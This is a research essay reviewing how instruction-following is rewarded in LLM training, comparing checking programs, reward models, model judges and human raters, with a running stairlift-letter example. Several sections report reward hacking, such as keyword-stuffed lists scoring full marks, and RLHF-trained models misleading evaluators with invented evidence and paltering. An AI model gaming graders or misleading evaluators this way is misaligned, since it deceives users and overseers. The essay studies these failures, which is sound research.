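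In June 2025, *VerIF* still described Tülu 3 as the only notable use of RLVR for following instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, then expanded the method. They took ordinary tasks from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and added up to six constraints to each, using a list of conflicting constraints to avoid contradictions. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts. They also wrote 29 new constraint types for training because they found that models had overfitted to those in IFEval.

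Their reward for one response is a sum over its constraints:

reward = Σ (check result × multiplier × weight)

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of a stairlift contract in five numbered points, in under 150 words, using the word "fee" twice. If each requirement is worth one point, "1. Fee. 2. Fee. 3. Stairs. 4. Lift. 5. Contract." earns all three. A sensible explanation can also earn three points, so the scoring doesn't particularly favor the meaningless list. But a sensible explanation that meets the other two requirements and runs to 160 words earns only two.

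*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to identify what this kind of reward leaves out. If x is the request, c is the set of constraints and y is a response, the rule gives

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) · p(y | x)

The left side is how likely y is as a response to the whole prompt. The first factor on the right is how likely y is to meet the constraints, and the second is how likely y would be as a response to the request alone. The program grades only the first factor. "Fee. Fee. Stairs." gets a perfect score on it, but would be a very unlikely reply to a request to explain the contract.

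A model starts this stage with some tendency to answer the request, and developers can protect it. OpenAI reduced InstructGPT's reward when the model drifted too far from its supervised version. Pyatkin and colleagues set the weight on this type of penalty to zero when they trained base models to reason before answering. They also suggested adding a preference model's score to the reward, so that it wouldn't depend only on meeting the constraints.

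Reinforcement learning for OLMo 3, a later model family from the same institute, included checkable instruction-following tasks. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that its RLVR checkpoints satisfied more constraints but gave worse responses than its preference-trained ones, the pattern crowding out would produce.

### Programs and judges in 2026

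DeepSeek's recipe for its V4 models divides tasks by how easy they are to verify. Simple rules or test cases work well as the reward for easily verified tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For harder-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek wrote rubrics and replaced the usual reward model with a generative one, which can reason in text about a response before scoring it.

The judge is the same model that DeepSeek is training. Reinforcement learning trains it both to write answers and to grade them, and DeepSeek reports that this required only a small set of human annotations. The judge can improve along with the writer. But if the model doesn't treat the fee clause as important when it writes an explanation, it might not when it grades one either. A rubric that lists the fee would help, but someone would have to think of including it.

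DeepSeek also trained versions with three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty. Length is about the easiest thing to measure in a response, and the penalty applies whether or not the task is easy to verify, so it adds an exact signal to tasks otherwise graded by a judge. The penalty was meant to control how long the model reasons, so it doesn't necessarily make final answers terse.

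According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model's reinforcement learning began with a single stage of RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), which covered everything from software engineering and mathematics to chat, safety and instruction-following. The word "verifiable" describes that mix only loosely. Because there were so many kinds of task, each supplied only a few examples per training batch. NVIDIA then trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers, and used them to train the final model.

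One of these teachers specialized in following instructions and in admitting uncertainty instead of making up facts. Its tasks included following strict formats, handling instructions that changed mid-conversation, and staying coherent over a long conversation. Either a program or a model judge graded the results. NVIDIA also mixed in preference training to keep the teacher from overfitting to these tasks and to preserve the quality of its responses. This suggests the developers thought crowding out was a risk worth guarding against, but it doesn't show how large the risk was.

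NVIDIA trained a separate "usability" teacher to produce data in five formats, including JSON and CSV, cite documents, and follow instructions about text formatting. It trained another teacher for chat with a generative reward model that compares two responses and can take written principles into account. Only the reward model's overall scores were used as the reward. NVIDIA noticed that larger models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model. Judges that reason before scoring reduced this, but substantial failures remained, and NVIDIA built a larger judge.

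The vaguest requirements were probably those in office work, where a good report or spreadsheet has to follow professional conventions that the prompt doesn't state. NVIDIA generated complete attempts with a strong model, trained on them, and then used parts of them in later reinforcement learning. Much of the signal about unstated requirements here came from imitation. As with the calm stairlift letter in supervised fine-tuning, an example can teach a requirement that would be hard to score.

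So developers also reward some things a program can't check, but how much is harder to establish. DeepSeek's description of its graders doesn't give the shares of tasks graded by rules and by rubrics, and NVIDIA doesn't give the split between programs and judges in training its instruction-following teacher. Judged instructions could have made up half of that teacher's training or a twentieth of it. Even if we knew the share of prompts of each kind, we wouldn't know how strongly each kind affected the model, since some prompts affect a model far more than others.

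### The aim on paper and the test that is easy to run

OpenAI publishes a different kind of document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described it as the company's formal framework for model behavior. That October, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explained that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but a more capable model also needs judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. At the same time, OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance, a kind of guidance that a program can sometimes check.

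By this standard, a model that leaves out the fee to keep the grandmother calm has failed, even if it met every explicit constraint. But the Spec describes how a model should behave, and a developer still needs a way to train that behavior. OpenAI reported that it was exploring methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. That could mean training on explanations and examples, which wouldn't need a grader to score every case. If OpenAI uses the Spec to grade responses, though, the judge has to infer the user's intent from the prompt, as InstructGPT's labelers did.

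Benchmark designers have a strong practical reason to avoid such judgments. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested three commercial models on up to twenty instructions at once. They wrote 24 instructions but excluded two, one asking for an analogy and the other for a counterargument, because only a model judge could grade them. The paper opens with a business prompt that requires valid JSON, a word limit, three citations and a fixed tone, yet none of the 24 instructions is about tone.

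Some of the 22 remaining instructions sound as if they need judgment but don't. In the "reasoning" category, a response must have a section headed "Reasoning" or "Assumptions", or state a confidence level as a number. A program can find the heading without assessing whether the assumptions below it are the important ones. Human auditors agreed completely with 18 of the 19 checking programs they reviewed, and 80% of the time with the other, which looks for named sources.

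Anand and Chattaraj had good reasons for this, since they wanted other researchers to be able to reproduce the results exactly and a judge would have added its own errors. But a developer who uses such a benchmark to choose between two training methods would not find out if one of them made the model worse at counterarguments. Checkability can therefore affect models through the selection between training methods that Christiano described, even when it has no part in the reward.

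### Do preferences reward vague instructions too?

Someone defending the decoupling argument could point out that preference training has never needed checkable instructions, because a labeler who ranks whole answers can reward tact, fairness or a good joke without saying why.

Generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of InstructGPT's prompts, while classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically, made up about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained separate versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. One reason Ouyang and colleagues suggested is that researchers design public tasks to be easy to score automatically, whereas customers mostly wanted generation and brainstorming.

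The comparison also gives the grading objection some support, since it suggests that practice on easily scored tasks doesn't carry over fully to open-ended ones. But it is weak evidence for either side, because the FLAN and T0 models learned from examples without any preference training, and the public tasks were less varied. InstructGPT had also trained on prompts from the same source as the test, though from different customers.

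Preferences do reward following vague instructions, but less reliably than a word count rewards following a length limit. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time across all prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't report separate figures for checkable and vague requirements. Some of the disagreement may have been about taste, where either answer would have satisfied the user. But disagreement about whether an explanation is reassuring would slow learning, as with the grader that was right about tone 60% of the time.

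Developers have rewarded models for following vague instructions since at least 2022, using human raters, reward models and now rubrics. Checking programs added a more exact reward for the instructions they can check. A narrower objection remains, because adding that reward can shift the balance of training even if the developer keeps all the old preference data.

### What a recipe can't show

Training documents record what developers rewarded, but a model may learn more or less than that. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and little of it was about code, but the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues thought this showed that it had generalized the notion of "following instructions", much as Ngo expected. They tested selected examples and didn't measure how often the model succeeded. GPT-3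 could also do these tasks with more careful prompting, so a good part of the ability must have come from pretraining.

Models can also fail to learn what they are rewarded for, even when a program can check the instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models with high scores on IFEval scored below 50% on 58 new types of checkable constraint. In Anand and Chattaraj's tests, compliance with format and length instructions fell the most as the number of instructions grew, although these instructions are among the easiest to grade. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the tests combined instructions at random and a few pairs contradict each other, such as writing at most 50 words and at least 150.

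The newest recipes make the connection between reward and behavior even less direct. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both train their final models to match the specialists' word-by-word predictions on text that the final model writes itself. A specialist can pass on a learned habit of explaining contracts honestly, or one of sounding reassuring and leaving out the fee, even though no grader scores honesty at this stage.

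## Tests of the graders: what raters, reward models and model judges can detect

A specialist model may pass on honest explanations or merely reassuring ones, depending partly on what its graders could notice. Researchers test a grader by having it judge responses that someone has already labeled more carefully, then counting its mistakes. The pattern of mistakes matters as well as the number, because a model can learn to exploit systematic errors, while random ones mostly slow its learning.

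### Human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that sounded confident, agreed with them or ran long. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,500 human comparisons from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. This isn't an error rate, because a list sometimes serves the reader better, but a model can satisfy this systematic preference without doing the task any better.

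Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes people worse at judging a model's answers. A small Llama 2 model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In separate runs, they trained it with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments and with one based on general chatbot preferences. Then 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

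Training barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators approved its answers more often, by 6.0 points after training with the specialized reward model and 9.4 points with the general one. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialized reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. A grader that passes 70.2% of wrong answers has a J (the gap between its pass rates for good and bad answers) of at most 0.3, even if it passes every right answer.

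These errors were systematic. With the specialized reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The model's arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and its invented evidence more convincing. A programming version of the experiment gave a similar result. Ten students had ten minutes per program and typically wrote two or three simple tests. The reward in training came from two similarly easy tests. Students' approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, and some of those programs passed every test the students wrote.

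Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later checked the code and found that the set-up made it hard for the model to succeed honestly. It cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. Their ICLR blog post describes a new run with the general reward model and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, with full passages given to both. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall.

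Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the run with the specialized reward model or the programming experiment. Even so, their findings mean that we can infer little from the 2024 figures about how often ordinary preference training misleads people. The figures do show that careful evaluators can become easier to fool when a model trains against a grader that can't check its answers. Developers can fix this in a reading test by showing the grader the passage, but they have no equivalent fix for "without alarming her", because the grandmother hasn't read the letter yet.

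*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides more evidence of the same kind of error. It compared a model before and after preference training. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about marketplaces, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A letter that correctly gives the stairlift's first-year fee and nothing more is an example of paltering. The same training produced both changes, but that alone doesn't establish that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

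### How far people agree about vague constraints

If two careful people disagree about whether a letter is reassuring, no grader can agree with both of them. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had 22 annotators check responses against lists of constraints for *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark for judges of instruction-following. If a constraint came with a script, the script graded it. Two people independently graded each response on the other constraints, and they gave the same verdict 92% of the time. But models had met about three quarters of the constraints, so people who mostly answered "yes" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.87 in a later round, when annotators checked verdicts that others had already reviewed.

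Agreement was higher in *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), where three annotators marked each constraint as met, partly met or not met. On the tenth of the benchmark that all three labeled, agreement was 0.88 by a similar measure.

These kappas cover both word counts and tone, so agreement on tone alone is probably lower. Wen, Niu and colleagues also removed instructions with ambiguous constraints, and kept only the 71.2% of response comparisons that two reviewers both considered correct and unambiguous. This makes the test of judges fairer, but users don't filter their prompts this way. Kappa can't distinguish random disagreement from a consistent difference in strictness between two annotators. Averaging more raters would reduce random disagreement, but it wouldn't remove a preference that most of them share.

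### Reward models

Reward models learn from human choices and can exaggerate patterns in those choices. Wen, Zhong and colleagues describe an early example, in which Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model against a reward model based on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The trained model learned to write longer, worse responses.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five such features, including length and jargon, by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature at a time while trying to keep everything else the same. They then asked three people which version they preferred. Across 100 pairs for each feature, four reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. For jargon and vague wording, they disagreed more than half the time.

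Vague wording here means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. In the stairlift example, a vague response would say "charges may be subject to periodic review" instead of "the fee can go up after the first year". If a reward model scores the vaguer sentence higher, training favors that sentence. This is the kind of systematic error that leads to apparent compliance.

Some of these preferences appeared only weakly in the training data. When only one of two answers had jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Extra training on examples that marked the exaggerated versions as worse cut the reward models' disagreement with people over vague wording by 22.8 points. It raised disagreement over flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the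 reward models had already favored flattery less than people did.

Attempts to correct a reward model's bias towards long answers can also overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers in a normal version of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An older reward model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Both errors are systematic, but the newer one would push a model towards clipped answers, which would help it follow a checkable instruction such as "under 150 words" but make it worse at following a vague one such as "take her through it gently".

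All five reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. Their accuracy in choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. These reward models would therefore tend to mark down a response that follows a user's instruction to say when the model is unsure. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing the corresponding signal from the reward model's internal activations. The method worked poorly for flattery and for preferences between the writing styles of different models.

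Reward models also miss plain violations. In one section of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the model must pick the best of four responses to an instruction with constraints that a short program could check. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In tests by Wen, Niu and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the benchmark's overall ranking in early 2026, was right 64.4% of the time. Two other reward models scored 38.8% and 34.4%, and the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.4%.

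### Programs and model judges

Developers can assign each part of an instruction to the grader that suits it. *VerIF* tested this in a pilot study on pairs of responses. In each pair, the worse response broke either only checkable constraints (length, format or keywords) or only vague ones (style or content). The table gives the share of pairs in which each method picked the better response.

| Method | Checkable constraints | Vague constraints |
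|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| Model judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Code and model judge | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Most of these scores are below the 50% that guessing would get, presumably because a method gets no credit when it gives both responses the same mark. GPT-4o supplied the benchmark's labels, and nobody checked them by hand, so some of the apparent mistakes may be GPT-4o's. Even so, the comparison shows a large difference between the methods. Code did far worse on vague constraints, while the model judge did worse on checkable ones, especially keywords and length.

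A larger test found the same weakness in counting. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built VIFBench, which has 820 instructions, each with a response. Of the responses, 391 follow their instruction and 429 don't. Every instruction combines checkable constraints with at least one about topic or tone. They asked GPT-4.1 to judge each response in several ways, and the J values below are calculated from their counts.

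| How GPT-4.1 graded | Wrongly passed (of 429) | Wrongly failed (of 391) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt with two examples | 347 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Automatically improved prompt | 41 | 173 | 0.46 |
| Discussion between three roles | 117 | 60 | 0.57 |
| One constraint at a time, no code | 81 | 49 | 0.69 |
| One constraint at a time, with code | 23 | 18 | 0.90 |

With the simple prompt, the judge passed almost everything, so nearly all its errors were failures to catch broken constraints. Its J of 0.19 is about the same as that of the grader in the earlier illustration that was right 60% of the time. Training a model against this judge would do little to make it meet constraints whose violations the judge misses. Changing the prompt made the judge too strict instead of too lenient, so a judge's bias depends on the prompt as well as the model.

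The judge had the most trouble with checkable constraints because it estimated word counts instead of counting. When code did the counting, 12 of the 18 remaining incorrect failing verdicts came from the judge's assessments of topic or tone. All 23 incorrect passing verdicts occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the response while copying it into the checking program, and the altered text followed the instruction.

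Su and colleagues chose topic and tone for VIFBench because they were the least subjective constraints available, and left out qualities such as clarity and fluency because people's answers would vary too much. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that judges can handle vague instructions in general. "In a positive tone" is much easier to judge than "without alarming her", since a cheerful letter could still alarm someone who has just learned that her bill will rise.

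Programs also make systematic errors, because a program that misses a case gets it wrong every time. *VerIF* inspected model-written code for checking simple constraints on length, format and keywords, and found almost no mistakes. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) asked five recent models to each write a small set of checks that would predict whether responses pass Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of new checkable constraints. The initial sets had F1 scores of 25.7 to 41.1, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both wrong passes and wrong failures. After repeated revision against labeled examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's set reached 81.5, and the others reached 39.5 to 59.1. Each small set had to cover many kinds of constraint, which is much harder than writing a separate check for each instruction. Even so, a model may write a poor check for a constraint that some program can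 check.

### Do graders improve as models do?

Weak graders may be a temporary problem, if newer models are better at grading vague instructions such as "without alarming her". *IF-RewardBench* is a good test of this because it compares older and newer judges with people on the same responses. The middle column below is an F1 score for spotting broken constraints, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column measures how well each judge ranked several responses to the same instruction, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

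| Judge | Spotting violations | Ranking responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.251 | 0.181 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| People | 0.744 | 0.755 |

The reply is right that model judges are improving. Gemini 3 Pro came fairly close to matching people at spotting violations, and judges released since then are probably better.

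Judges did best on constraints about numbers and format, and fell furthest behind people on style and on what Wen, Niu and colleagues call "situation", where a verdict depends on social context. The model judge in *VerIF* showed the reverse pattern. The tests differed in their labels and methods, but part of the reason may be that newer judges are better at counting. If so, judges have improved more on constraints that a program could already check than on vague ones.

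Some of these errors are random, and developers can reduce them by asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict. With five votes, the ranking score of GLM-4.6, an openly available Chinese model, rose from 0.422 to 0.484. Going beyond five votes didn't help, and Qwen-3-32B gained almost nothing from voting. Most of the gap between the judges and people therefore came from mistakes that the judges made repeatedly. Some of these mistakes had an obvious pattern. When a developer's standing instructions conflicted with a user's request, most judges preferred the response that obeyed the user, although the standing instructions should have taken priority. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474 in these cases, far worse than chance.

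*MCJudgeBench* tested newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on responses from a small model. The responses fully met 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that approved everything would be right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 85.8% of the time, and eight of the eleven judge configurations scored below 85.0%. However, these judges caught many violations, all of which blanket approval would miss. On a measure that gives equal weight to the categories of met, partly met and unmet constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.637, about twice the score for blanket approval.

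The most worrying errors concerned constraints that a response only partly met. Most judges marked these as fully met more often than as partly met. There were only 33 such constraints, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the leniency is systematic. For example, a letter saying that "some charges may vary" only partly meets a requirement to mention the fee rise. If a judge passes it, a clearer letter earns no extra reward.

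Lee and colleagues also found random error in the same judges. When they repeated each judgment five times, GPT-5.2 with reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 14.7% of constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning on 5.2%. Reordering or reformatting the grading prompt also changed some verdicts, but for most judges these changes corrected mistakes about as often as they introduced them. Several judges were least stable when deciding whether a response was faithful to a source, as a grader must when comparing the letter with the contract.

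Wen, Niu and colleagues found that responses from stronger models were harder to judge, probably because they were better and varied less in quality. A developer who upgrades both the judge and the model it grades may therefore gain less than the table suggests, particularly if the same model writes and grades, as at DeepSeek.

Human labels are also poor evidence of a model judge's accuracy once the judge checks more carefully than the annotators. If both annotators overlook the missing fee clause, a judge that detects it loses a point for disagreeing with them.

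## Experiments on how much instruction-following comes from pretraining

A grader that misses the fee clause does less damage if the model could already recognize an honest explanation, and tended to give one, before grading. Several experiments suggest that much of the ability to follow instructions comes from pretraining, as we would expect from Ngo's argument. If so, grading might mostly change a model's style and priorities.

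### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the resulting model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They judged it at least as good as the answer from DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

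To explain this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They checked 50 of the model's answers by hand, and 44 met the prompt's requirements. Most of those prompts resembled a training example in format, but the model still met the requirements on 16 of 20 prompts that didn't.

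Each of the 1,000 examples still paired an instruction with a response that followed it, so the model could have learned the connection from them.

### Training without the instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed that possibility in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by deleting the instructions from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model p(y | x), the probability of response y given instruction x. Training on responses alone teaches only p(y), or what good responses look like in general. In the stairlift example, the model would see the calm 140-word letter but never the request for it. In a blog post about the paper, Hewitt recalled expecting this to produce "a nonsense model".

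The experiments used two small base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. One version of each was fine-tuned on only the responses in the LIMA dataset, and another on both the instructions and the responses. A model judge compared the two versions' answers to a standard set of prompts, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean that deleting the instructions made no difference. Against the Llama model trained with instructions, the response-only version won 43.3% of the time, and the base model without fine-tuning won 2.4%.

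Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Rewriting the responses that began by restating the instruction made almost no difference. The model also still won 41.8% of the time when the prompt format used the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead of "user" and "assistant", which might have given it a hint.

Base models can apparently match responses to instructions. Given an instruction, the Llama base model assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it assigns even higher probabilities to other continuations, such as more questions. Training on responses makes answers of any kind more probable, and the model can then use its existing ability to match responses to instructions to produce a relevant one.

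The next experiment kept the instructions but trained each model on a single narrow task. One model was trained on only 571 poems with their titles, and another on only 1,000 school mathematics problems. The table gives win rates against the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

| What the model learned from | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
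| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| No training, three hand-written rules | 24.4% | – |

When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered the question instead of writing a poem. The other models also answered it, except the chess model, which produced a chess game. The mathematics model kept the format of its training data on problems very similar to those in the data. On most other prompts, the only trace of that format was that its responses ended with four hash signs and a number.

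For the last row, Hewitt and colleagues didn't train the model at all. They multiplied its probability for each possible next word w, given the text x so far, by a probability from a short program:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x)

The program applies three rules. The first steadily raises the score for ending the text, by up to 15 points over 250 tokens. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example lowering "should" by 6 points and raising some formatting marks by 1. The third subtracts 1.5 points from the score of any word already used. The scores are exponents, so losing 1.5 points makes a word less than a quarter as likely relative to the others, and losing 6 makes it about 400 times less likely.

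None of these rules interprets the instruction, so any understanding in the answers must come from the base model. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The answers weren't very good, though. Of three published samples that weren't hand-picked, Hewitt and colleagues thought only one, about the rules of kickball, answered the question well. Hewitt also doubts that fine-tuned models learn these particular rules, so the experiment shows only that a very simple change can be enough to make a base model follow instructions.

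Pretraining may also teach instruction-following more directly than its name suggests. Developers increasingly add instruction data to it, and Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama 2. They found similar results with OLMo, whose developers hadn't intentionally added any. But any large collection of web text contains questions followed by answers that someone wrote to satisfy the person asking.

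### Do the results cover vague or demanding instructions?

A win rate is based on judging each answer as a whole, so it measures general helpfulness and can hide large failures. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one Llama 3 model on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA model was right 14.7% of the time and the mathematics model 46.5%. GPT-4o still preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time, apparently because they read like a chatbot's. A judge this easily swayed by style could also make Hewitt and colleagues' models look better than they were.

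In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) repeated the response-only training on four newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and had people rate the answers. Raters accepted an average of 90% of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers across three training sets. An and colleagues then used 500 demanding instructions and counted how many of each instruction's requirements the models met.

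| Base model | Trained with instructions | Responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79% | 74% |

In one case, the prompt asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets and separated by semicolons. The response-only model wrote reasonable questions but put the keywords first and used commas. An and colleagues inspected answers that had lost to the ordinary model's and found that some had lost because of their formatting.

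Models do seem to need practice to follow checkable requirements. Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, kept rising as they added training examples, and that the type of example mattered. Their fitted curves put an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at about 64% after training on 5,000 prompts full of constraints, but only about 49% after training on 15,000 ordinary prompts, such as "How do I start running?"

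A test on more recent models had a similar result. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a base model needs to do a task well. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a certain score when given access to the model. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the model. For the largest OLMo 3 model, 4,358 bits, or about 550 bytes, were enough to raise accuracy in school mathematics to 72.2%. Reaching the best IFEval scores took over ten million bits, or more than a megabyte. That is still far less than the terabytes of pretraining text, and they count it as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

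However, they measured instruction-following only with IFEval, which doesn't test tone or fairness and doesn't always test understanding. A version of the smaller OLMo 3 model with no pretraining could reach 26.6% on it, presumably because even nonsense can meet requirements such as avoiding commas.

These results give the decoupling argument some indirect support. Lightly trained models seem weakest at exact requirements, which programs can grade, so rewarding those may teach models what they lack, while pretraining supplies much of the rest of instruction-following. But none of these scores separates vague requirements from checkable ones, and a model that puts keywords in the wrong place may also have missed the tone.

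An and colleagues' work on refusals comes closer to testing judgment. They trained models on 1,000 ordinary responses and between 100 and 500 refusals, again without showing the models any of the requests. The trained models then refused many unsafe requests, nearly as often as models that had seen such requests in training, and didn't refuse harmless ones much more often. No short program can decide whether a request is unsafe, so the models were applying a vague concept that they had mostly learned in pretraining. But recognizing a dangerous request is a very different task from writing a letter that doesn't alarm someone.

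Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, test vague and checkable requirements separately. They gave 16 base models pairs of responses, one meeting every criterion in a rubric and one breaking some of them, and recorded which the model preferred. The average score was 52.0% for vague criteria (safety, persona and usefulness) and 49.8% for checkable ones (format, length and required or forbidden content). Some models scored below 40%, so it isn't clear what guessing would score, and the figures may not reflect much understanding of either kind. They still suggest that base models recognize violations of vague requirements about as well as violations of checkable ones.

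### Having a concept and acting on it

Li and colleagues warn that a model may recognize a good response without being able to write one. Even a model that can write one may not do so, and the decoupling argument holds only if it does.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a property from the internal activity of several openly available base models and their instruction-tuned versions. He then asked the models about the same property. In every model, the probes were right almost every time about whether a statement containing a negation was true. Several base models still answered badly, and instruction tuning fixed their answers. This fits the optimistic account, in which later training teaches a model to use information it already has.

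But later training can make a model use its knowledge less well. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. The probes could separate the two kinds of text, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Instruction tuning made the answers worse on average. Simple word counts could also separate the texts, so the probes may have detected something simpler than a concept of authorship. The evidence for a real concept is stronger with negated statements.

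Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. Probe results on the texts themselves hardly changed. The small training signal changed how the model used its knowledge, and the direction of the change depended on the kind of text.

The same could happen with the stairlift letter. If graders reward letters that leave out the fee, training can lead a model to give less weight to what it knows about the fee without erasing that knowledge. The refusals in An and colleagues' paper are a harmless case of this, since the model still understands the request but has learned not to carry it out. If a few hundred examples or three crude rules can get a model to follow instructions, fairly small changes may also redirect that behavior.

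### Light tuning and long reinforcement learning

Current training uses far more data and computation than any of these experiments. Hewitt and colleagues used 1,030 examples. OLMo 3 Instruct learned from 2 million fine-tuning prompts, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 reinforcement learning prompts, according to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that about 4.9 million GPU hours went into producing synthetic data for the OLMo 3 models' later training and filtering their reinforcement learning prompts.

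Reinforcement learning can also reward responses that nobody would have chosen as examples, such as "Fee. Fee. Stairs." A model trained on LIMA's responses isn't scored by a grader, so it can't learn to exploit one. The light-tuning results therefore show how a model behaves before reinforcement learning, but provide little evidence of how it would behave after long training with a flawed grader. Experiments that reward base models directly for meeting constraints test this better.

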